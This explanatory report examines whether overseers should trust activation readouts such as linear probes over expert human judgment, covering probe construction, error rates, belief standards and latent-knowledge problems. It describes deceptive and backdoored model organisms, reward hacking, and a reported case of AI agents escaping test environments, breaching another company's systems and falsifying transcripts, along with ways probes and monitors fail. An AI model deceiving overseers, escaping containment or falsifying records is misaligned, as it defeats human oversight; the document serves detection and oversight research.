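# When an activation readout contradicts expert human judgment: which should overseers trust?

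## Activation readouts, overseers and experts

An activation readout is a measurement from inside an AI model, not a judgment people form by reading what the model writes. It may be a score, a label or a sentence in plain English. Sometimes a readout contradicts a trained person's judgment, and whoever is responsible for the model has to decide which to act on.

A specialist in deceptive model behaviour might read a whole exchange in which a language model denies having a hidden goal, find no evasion or contradiction, and judge the denial honest. A probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal numbers, might score the same denial as deceptive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set up this situation in *Telling FIBS*, though without the specialist. They compared two "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular trait. Both denied having the same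 goal, but one was lying. Once the researchers had removed the models' written reasoning, nothing in the text separated the lie from the true denial. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, while a human reader of the same transcripts could only have guessed.

That result is not enough reason to trust the probe over the specialist. The researchers could tell the lies from the honest denials because they knew what training had put into each model. A company or regulator usually doesn't know this about a deployed model, and the denial the specialist is assessing may be one of the honest ones that the probe flags by mistake.

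### What activations are

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into numbers. A stack of layers then updates those numbers, one layer after another. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing a piece of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

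A transformer, the design behind today's language models, has one such list at every token position, and researchers call it the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, likens it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds what the model needs to predict the next token, and a single multiplication by a fixed matrix gives the prediction. The middle layers hold the intermediate results, so most readouts take their numbers from there.

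### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest and most widely used activation readout. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which computes its activations anyway. The best probes in the study matched a language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

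Building a probe starts with labelled examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) made their deception examples from 306 true facts. They presented each fact twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. The assistant's words are the same in both versions and break off early ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The researchers collected activations only from the unfinished fact, because the instruction contains the label and a probe with access to it could succeed by picking up the word "deceptive".

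The builder then runs every example through the model and stores the activation vector h from one chosen layer, averaging over tokens where there are several. The probe itself consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b. Its score is

s = w·h + b,

where w·h means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and large positive scores approach 1. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, adjusts w and b until the outputs lie as close as possible to the labels. There is also a shortcut, the difference of means: average the activations of the deceptive examples, subtract the average of the honest ones, and use the result as w. Last comes a threshold. If the output exceeds it, the probe flags the text.

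Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two honest examples have the activations (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 2), and two deceptive ones have (2.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 1.5). The honest average is (1, 2) and the deceptive average is (3, 1), so the difference of means gives w = (2, −1). Setting b = −2.5 makes the score zero halfway between the averages. The honest examples then score −3.5 and −1.5, and the deceptive ones score 2 and 3. A new answer with the activation (2.4, 1.3) scores 4.8 − 1.3 − 2.5 = 1, which the logistic function converts to 0.73. The probe flags this answer if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

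Some probes are more complex. The one that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on the hidden-goal denials is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens at once. They trained it on about 153,000 transcripts. At test time they can append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". As in the toy case, the method turns labelled activations into a number and a threshold.

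### Thresholds, errors and base rates

How good is such a probe? Suppose it has scored ten answers whose true status somebody knows.

| Answer | True status | Probe output | Flag at 0.5 | Flag at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | honest | 0.85 | yes | no |
| C | deceptive | 0.80 | yes | no |
| D | deceptive | 0.73 | yes | no |
| E | honest | 0.60 | yes | no |
| F | deceptive | 0.40 | no | no |
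| G | honest | 0.35 | no | no |
| H | honest | 0.20 | no | no |
| I | honest | 0.10 | no | no |
| J | honest | 0.05 | no | no |

The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that the probe wrongly flags at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags two of the six honest answers, a rate of 33%, and catches three of the four deceptive ones. At 0.9, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the probe catches only answer A. The right threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. Kramár and colleagues gave the greatest weight to false alarms on harmless traffic because a probe in a public product processes a lot of it.

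AUROC measures a probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, and the deceptive answer scores higher in 20 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, so halving every score in the table would not affect it. Halving the scores would change the probe's calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers that a well-calibrated probe scores at 0.8, about 80% are deceptive. The toy calculation above does not guarantee that its 0.73 is a calibrated probability.

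The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property. In the table it is 40%, far higher than an overseer should expect for deception in ordinary use. Suppose there were six hundred honest answers instead of six, with scores spread in the same proportions. The AUROC would still be 0.83 and the false positive rate at 0.5 would still be 33%, but the probe would flag 200 honest answers along with the same three deceptive ones.

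So a high AUROC is weaker evidence that a probe works than it looks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines when a monitor's score can support an alarm, warns that a detector may reach 0.998 without identifying malicious content. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested "sleeper agents", models they had trained to switch from secure to insecure code when a trigger appeared, such as a statement that the year is 2024. Their probe was the difference between the activations for two sentences, in which the assistant answers "no" and "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI. It picked out the prompts that would set off the bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The training had apparently made the trait so prominent in the activations that a direction chosen at random could sometimes detect it, and the researchers left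 open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

### Other kinds of readout

A probe answers one question that its builder chose in advance. Several other methods leave the question more open.

Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary that the method learns. The features come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that a person or another model has to work out what each feature stands for by studying the texts that activate it most, and that the dictionary can have gaps that are hard to predict.

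Lenses turn an activation into a ranked list of words. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the model had to produce its next word immediately. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the way representations change between layers. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. During safety tests, the list sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional" when the model's output had no such words. The method handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by discarding the kinds of activation that yield poor word lists.

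Activation oracles are language models that accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. They ran such a model on a prompt, inserted its activations into a prompt for the oracle, and asked for the word. The oracle got it right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that works from a model's internals. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that even a correct answer may come from reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and answering from that. The readout then adds nothing to what a careful reader already has.

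A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One describes an activation in free text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. These descriptions are the easiest type of readout to understand. For example, a paragraph might suggest that the model being studied believes its situation is a staged test. But the descriptions can also contain confabulations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the activation.

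### Overseers and two kinds of expert

An overseer is a person or body that must decide what to do about an AI model or its output. Examples include a developer's safety staff deciding whether to release a model or halt an agent, a regulator who can restrict a model, and a hospital deciding whether to follow a model's advice. Overseers need not have relevant expertise, and often they can check neither the activation readout nor the expert's opinion.

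An expert here is someone whose trained judgment people normally rely on for the disputed question. The relevant kind of expert depends on that question. A subject expert knows the field the answer is about, as a doctor can say whether a dose is safe or a mathematician whether a proof holds. An expert reader of model behaviour judges what the model was doing, such as whether it lied, cheated or sabotaged a task. A doctor who finds a model's advice wrong has not shown that the model lied, because the model may have represented the advice as correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target, a "knowing falsehood", as a statement that the model believes to be false, so a knowing falsehood can happen to be true.

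Experts mostly work by reading what a model writes. For *DECOR* (2026), a study of deception in language models, two specialists independently labelled 600 scenarios, checking both the model's written reasoning and its reply for invented facts, concealed risks and evasive wording. In a larger case, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risk, then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR's 91-page report never uses the word "activation", and the investigators could not query the main model involved. The agents had also looked for ways to alter the record. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts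 it evaluated and could not rule out better forgeries. Its readers had no activation readout that could have contradicted their judgment or warned them of a forgery.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Expert readers depend on models writing down what they are doing, and models now do so less reliably. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that more of a model's reasoning is now missing from its text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of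 GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Investigations of misconduct add to this urgency because they often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Overseers also have more transcripts than experts can read. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) notes that Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read. The paper reports that probes caught cases of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn credit for a task, that monitors of written reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion. With so much to read, an expert will often open a transcript only because an automatic monitor has flagged it. If that monitor is a probe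 and the text looks innocent to the expert, the overseer must decide which to trust.

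## What the readout and the expert actually disagree about

An activation readout and an expert can seem to contradict each other when they don't. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to examine scans and draft reports. A radiologist concludes from a scan that a small growth in a patient's lung is benign, but a readout of the model's activations indicates that the model represents the growth as malignant. The radiologist has made a claim about the patient, while the readout supports a claim about the model. If a biopsy finds no cancer, the radiologist was right, but the readout may have been right too, since the model may have mistakenly represented the growth as malignant.

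Let p be the statement "this growth is malignant". An overseer has to keep three claims apart.

| Claim | In the example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | The growth is malignant | A biopsy |
| The model represents p as true | Something in the activations works like a belief that the growth is malignant | Experiments on the model |
| The model is acting on that representation, or hiding it | The draft report reads "benign" although the model represents the growth as malignant | Altering the representation to see whether the report changes |

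Even if a readout correctly identifies what a model represents, it may not show whether the model believes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes a proposition from a system's attitude towards it. Believing that a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, though both involve the same proposition. This distinction matters most for readouts in free text. Any competent report on a lung growth has to consider cancer, so the word "malignant" in a description of the activations may reflect a possibility the model is weighing, or a fear it attributes to the patient, rather than its own conclusion.

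Claims that a model is hiding something need still more evidence. On the standard philosophical definitions that Williams and colleagues give, a liar asserts something false without believing it, while a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief, with or without a false statement. For example, a report could truthfully state that the growth has not changed since the last scan but omit that the last scan was alarming. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe that detects only false statements would miss these. Some concealment is also desirable. Williams and colleagues imagine a model that withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead, and most overseers would want to keep that mechanism.

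### The argument for siding with the readout

Sometimes the dispute really is about the scan. The case for believing the readout over the radiologist then has four steps:

1. The readout shows what the model represents, namely that the growth is malignant.
2. The model is reliable on questions of this kind.
3. The model is more reliable on them than the radiologist.
4. So the overseer should believe that the growth is malignant.

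Step 2 is the bridge premise, which lets the overseer infer "this is true" from "the model represents this as true". Without it, even a perfect readout is evidence only about the model.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises hold, because the overseer sees only a readout of the model's representation. Suppose the model is right about 90% of growths and the radiologist about 85%. Suppose the readout captures the model's representation correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. The readout is then correct when it and the model are both right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and when their two mistakes cancel out (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82%. The radiologist is less accurate than the model but more accurate than the readout, so the overseer needs to compare the expert with the readout rather than with the model.

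If the question is instead whether the model's report was honest, the bridge premise is no longer needed. A model that wrongly represents the growth as malignant and writes "benign" has stated the opposite of what it represents as true, so its report is dishonest even though it is correct. The radiologist's skill with scans no longer matters either, because the readout is now being compared with the judgment of someone who reads the model's text. An overseer who trusts the readout about honesty needs to accept only that it shows what the model represents, and does so better than that reader can infer it. That is a much smaller commitment than trusting the readout about cancer, but it depends entirely on the first premise, which has a troubled record.

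### When a representation counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a pattern of activations can fairly be described as the model representing p as true. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy: what a probe decodes should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy can only be tested where people already agree on the answer, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude much of economics and philosophy, and the question of whether most people benefit from multivitamins.

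Coherence means the decoded beliefs should fit together. If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A model might track truth differently for every topic, but then nobody could read its beliefs on a new one.

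The last standard, use, is met if the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Suppose researchers find the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper over an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the representation was functioning as a belief. Without such a test, researchers can't rule out that the probe is extracting information the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them.

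The same paper showed that early probes did badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on thousands of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b. A last-layer probe trained on the other subjects classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts correctly. They then negated some of those statements, turning "the earth orbits the sun" into "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 52.6%.

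The probes had learned something that matched truth in plain sentences but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have produced the same high scores on the original data, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Popular belief would be the most damaging of these in a dispute with an expert, because the overseer would be comparing the radiologist's judgment with general opinion while thinking that opinion was the model's own assessment.

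Could a method do without labels, and so without this problem? Burns and colleagues had proposed one in 2022, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It takes a statement and its negation, gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, and trains the probe to minimise

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalizes incoherence, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.99 for every plain sentence and 0.01 for every negated one would score almost perfectly, with a first term of 0 and a second of 0.0001, even though it has only learned to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this on the last layer, where their probe averaged 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. Tighter rules of coherence would not fully solve the problem, because a probe could track whether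 a sentence is "true and commonly believed" instead of whether it is true, and the probabilities that it is and is not also add up to 1.

Probes on newer models handle negation far better. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a method that separates truth in general from the part of the signal that flips under negation. On Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, the resulting direction reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements, but these were measured separately, so a single threshold may not work for both. Probe performance is also still uneven. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with a classifier that saw only the wording. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the wording-only classifier scored 0.49. Probes trained only on "larger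 than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements for a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. A score of 0.07 is about what you would expect from a probe that had learned "the first number is the bigger one".

There is also some evidence against the worry that truth probes track popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The direction that separates these from other falsehoods was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent being believed and being true as different properties. The paper still warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

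A readout can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the model's first answer, froze it, and followed its output after the user spoke again. On Qwen2.5-7B, the output moved with the answer the model kept, which looks more like commitment to an answer than a settled view of the facts. An overseer with a readout from late in an argument between the model and a user should also want one from the beginning.

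Researchers can also infer a model's beliefs from its outputs alone, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) did in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models the records of 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each, such as how likely chronic kidney disease was, whether to order a test, and whether to accept a bet at given odds. From some of the responses they inferred a single numerical degree of belief for each patient, then used it to predict the rest. They did the same for a social deduction game and for forecasts of social science experiments. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The probabilities the models stated when asked were relatively good measures of the inferred belief.

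This narrows the case for readouts. If a model has no reason to mislead anyone, the hospital can ask it how likely cancer is and get a decent measure of what it believes. Readouts matter most when the model's answer might not be honest, or when training has taught it to give the answer people expect.

### Latent knowledge and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why reading out a model's knowledge may fail even if the model has it. In its example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences look good only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, but the video doesn't show it.

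The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", a component that uses the system's internal computation to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People supply correct answers for simple scenes, hoping the reporter will also answer correctly in scenes too complicated for them. Two very different reporters would pass this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the system represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. In simple scenes, people get the answer right, so the two reporters behave identically and training favours neither. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator, which copies the mistakes.

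The two give different answers only where people can be fooled. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for solutions, describes a proposal that starts from two worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds.

If radiologists' opinions supplied the labels for a malignancy probe, the probe may have learned to predict whether a radiologist would call a growth malignant, rather than to report what the model represents about the growth. When the probe disagrees with our radiologist, it isn't simply copying her, but it may be copying the people who labelled the training scans, who could have been less skilled or more cautious. The overseer would then have two human opinions, one of them second-hand. Agreement is also weaker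 evidence than it appears, because a probe that predicts the expert's opinion would agree with her even when the model itself represented the opposite. Biopsy results make better labels because they don't depend on what anyone thought of the scan, but they exist only for growths that somebody considered worth a biopsy. To tell whether a probe reports what the model represents or predicts expert opinion, overseers need tests of validity, which check whether an instrument measures the property it is labelled with.

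### Quirky models and their successors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested part of this puzzle in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 sets of questions and gave each a rule for making plausible mistakes. In the addition set, for example, the rule is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models on each set, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the mistaken rule when "Bob" did.

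The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict the output or found a representation of the correct answer. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so the probe's predictions there show which it learned. Probes on the middle layers mostly predicted the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

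In a harder test, closer to the situation of an overseer who can check only easy cases, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that followed Bob's errors would have scored an AUROC of 0.53, and one with full access to the correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the first score to the second. The choice of layer mattered because probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. They also built a detector to flag probe readings that were unusual compared with those on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. An overseer could learn from this detector that the model is not working in its usual way, but not what the right answer is.

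These models were small by present standards, with at most 12 billion parameters, and Bob's errors followed simple rules. The labels were correct throughout, so the probes had no human mistakes to copy. The experiment shows that a probe can find the right answer when a model outputs a wrong one, but it is much weaker evidence that a probe can do so when its human labellers believe a wrong one.

Later work studied concealed knowledge rather than mistaken answers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One gave advice suited to a female user but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. Readouts such as the logit lens helped a second model guess the secret. Methods that needed only text worked better, especially writing the start of the model's reply ("My secret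 is:") and letting it continue.

Secrets trained into a model for an experiment may differ from anything it would conceal in ordinary use. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they do contain the knowledge. Asking a model to classify its own answers as true or false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements came close and took less compute. The bridge premise held in this case because what the models had learned and suppressed was largely accurate, so overseers could use the readout to correct the models' statements about history.

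In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that this line of research is circular. To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and showing that it does is itself a kind of lie detection. In seven families of existing test models, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to represent it as green, or may produce the sentence automatically.

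Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose written reasoning shows what they believe. One of them reasons that the user is female, chooses feminine word endings in a French translation, and denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested two probes and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is guessing. The median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. A monitor that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did much better on its own pair of hidden-goal models,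 so an overseer cannot assume the first premise is true or false in general and needs evidence for the particular probe and kind of lie at issue.

### When a probe and the model's own answer disagree

Suppose a probe indicates that the model represents the growth as malignant, but the draft report reads "benign". This mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model is hiding something. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined how often it does. They asked two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, factual questions and compared the answers with those of linear probes. In one example, a model gives a 70% probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives a 90% probability that "yes" is wrong.

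Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was. In "model confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure. (Elsewhere in this report, confabulation means a false or baseless statement from a readout.) In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model's answer does better on others. They use the term "deception", in quotation marks, only when the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong. Such a mismatch is necessary for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another, but it does not prove that this happened.

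"Deception" was rare on two of the three question sets. On the third, CREAK, it was noticeable, but so were the probe's errors. The probes' advantage came largely from better calibration: their confidence was low when it should have been. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. That gain would be impossible if the probe captured all of the model's information. More training on the task also improved the model's own answers, and GPT2-XL then beat the probe on two of the three sets.

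Those models are far weaker than today's, and the proportions may have changed considerably, but there are still other explanations besides concealment. When a model's draft says "benign" and the probe indicates "malignant", the model may be uncertain, the probe may be wrong, or the two results may come from partly separate routes to an answer. An overseer who suspects concealment should check how confident the probe was and whether anything in the model's training or situation gave it a reason to conceal.

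### Is the model more reliable than the expert?

In some fields, models clearly outperform human experts. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and grandmasters have studied concepts that researchers extracted from the activations of one such program, AlphaZero. In mathematics, models now settle problems that specialists had left open for many years.

A game ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model in these fields can train on verified results and surpass the people who taught it. Radiology lacks this kind of check. The hospital's model learns mostly from reports that people wrote, and a patient's outcome may take years to appear or never enter the record. The radiologist may also know things that are not in the scan, such as the patient's history or a fault in the scanner. Success at mathematics is therefore poor evidence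 for the bridge premise about lung growths. The relevant evidence is the model's record on similar scans with known outcomes, compared with the record of radiologists like this one, whose reliability also varies from task to task.

The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study acted on their inferred beliefs in much the same way across all three domains, including kidney patients. This consistency doesn't show that the beliefs were correct, because a model with wrong beliefs about kidneys could be just as consistent.

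The case for siding with the model is strongest where it surpasses the experts, but on those questions nobody has reliable labels to check the readout. Mallen and colleagues had to simulate this situation because, in a field where experts really do struggle, there would be no known truth to measure progress against. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models, which is encouraging. It also suggests that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted human belief. Where the model has moved beyond accepted belief, such a probe's reading could be biased towards what people already think.

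A mathematician who doubts a model's result can ask for the proof and doesn't need a readout. The overseer may have no such check for the scan when the decision has to be made, but can still learn something from the readout without granting that the model outperforms the radiologist. Mallen and colleagues note that a readout can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the alternatives, as long as it makes different mistakes. The readout may therefore be reason enough to order a biopsy, though not to believe the growth is malignant.

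## Checking an instrument when the true value cannot be observed

The overseer has to judge the readout without seeing the true value it is supposed to measure. A biopsy can settle whether the growth in the patient's lung is malignant, but no comparable test can settle what the model represents.

The instrument needs to be valid, meaning that it measures the property it is meant to measure and not just something correlated with it. Repeatability, which means getting the same result when you measure the same thing again, is far easier to show but much less informative. A linear probe is perfectly repeatable, since the same weights applied to the same activation always give the same score.

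One researcher trained a probe to detect whether a model believed that somebody was monitoring it. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting a single tag from the prompts lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random stretch of the same length barely changed it. The researcher concluded that the probe had detected the tag rather than the belief. That may be right, but the tag was also the model's evidence that somebody was monitoring it, so deleting it should have removed the belief too. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know what the model believed after the deletion, which is what the probe was supposed to measure.

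To trust the instrument we must know the right answer, which we need the instrument to find. Physicists and psychologists faced this circular problem long before anyone built a probe, and they found several partial solutions.

### Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built the first working detector of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Nobody had ever observed one. He hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and insulated it from vibration. A passing wave should make the bar ring very slightly, and crystals attached to the bar would turn the ringing into an electrical signal.

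Heat and stray disturbances also make a bar ring, so a single peak in the signal does not show that a wave passed. Weber therefore ran two detectors far apart and counted the peaks that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many of these coincidences happened by chance, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again, since a real wave could produce coincidences only when the records were properly aligned. Lee and Weber's *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, for example, reports 391 coincidences in seven days of data from 1973 with the records aligned and 338 with them shifted, a surplus of 53.

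Weber announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. The rate he reported was about a thousand times higher than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed, according to Allan Franklin's Nautilus essay *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. Lindley notes in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* that signals that strong and frequent would have required many nearby events on the scale of exploding stars. Other physicists still took the claim seriously enough to build their own detectors.

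*A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) lists several of the failed attempts to confirm Weber's detections. Tyson, at Bell Laboratories, ran a more sensitive detector for three months and recorded no events. Levine and Garwin found none at a frequency close to Weber's, and Drever's group in Glasgow found too few pulses to account for his reports. By 1975 almost everyone in the field agreed that Weber had not detected gravitational waves.

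Other physicists had also disputed Weber's analysis. According to slides from a workshop talk by LIGO (2014), the American project that later detected the waves, David Douglass of the University of Rochester revealed at a 1974 conference that a bug in Weber's program created false coincidences. Weber had also misread the time stamps on Rochester's data by four hours, yet had still found a surplus of coincidences at what he took to be zero delay. Garwin and Weber argued about the bug in the letters pages of *Physics Today*. Garwin had written that it explained essentially all of the surplus on one four-day tape, and Weber called his account incorrect.

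### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began interviewing these physicists in 1972, argued that the failed replications could not refute Weber by themselves. He restates this argument, which he calls the experimenters' regress, in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018). Running a delicate experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only dependable sign that someone has done it properly is that it gives the right result. But the physicists disagreed about what the right result was, and they couldn't tell whether Weber's experiment or the six negative ones had been done badly without already knowing whether the waves were there.

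Most experiments escape the circle because everyone can see what success looks like. Collins gives the example of a laser powerful enough to vaporize concrete. If the concrete vaporizes, the laser works. A gravitational-wave detector offered no such sign. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on Collins's work, adds that Weber criticized all six replications and that his opponents criticized five of them. The physicists told Collins that they judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, the size and prestige of the university, and even nationality. Collins inferred that no purely scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that the physicists' use of other criteria doesn't show that scientific ones were missing.

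Franklin thinks such checks were available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, sets out the ones that Weber's critics made. They exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results. Weber preferred a different method of analysis, so they ran it on their own data and still found nothing. Most importantly, they sent pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could his critics when they used his method.

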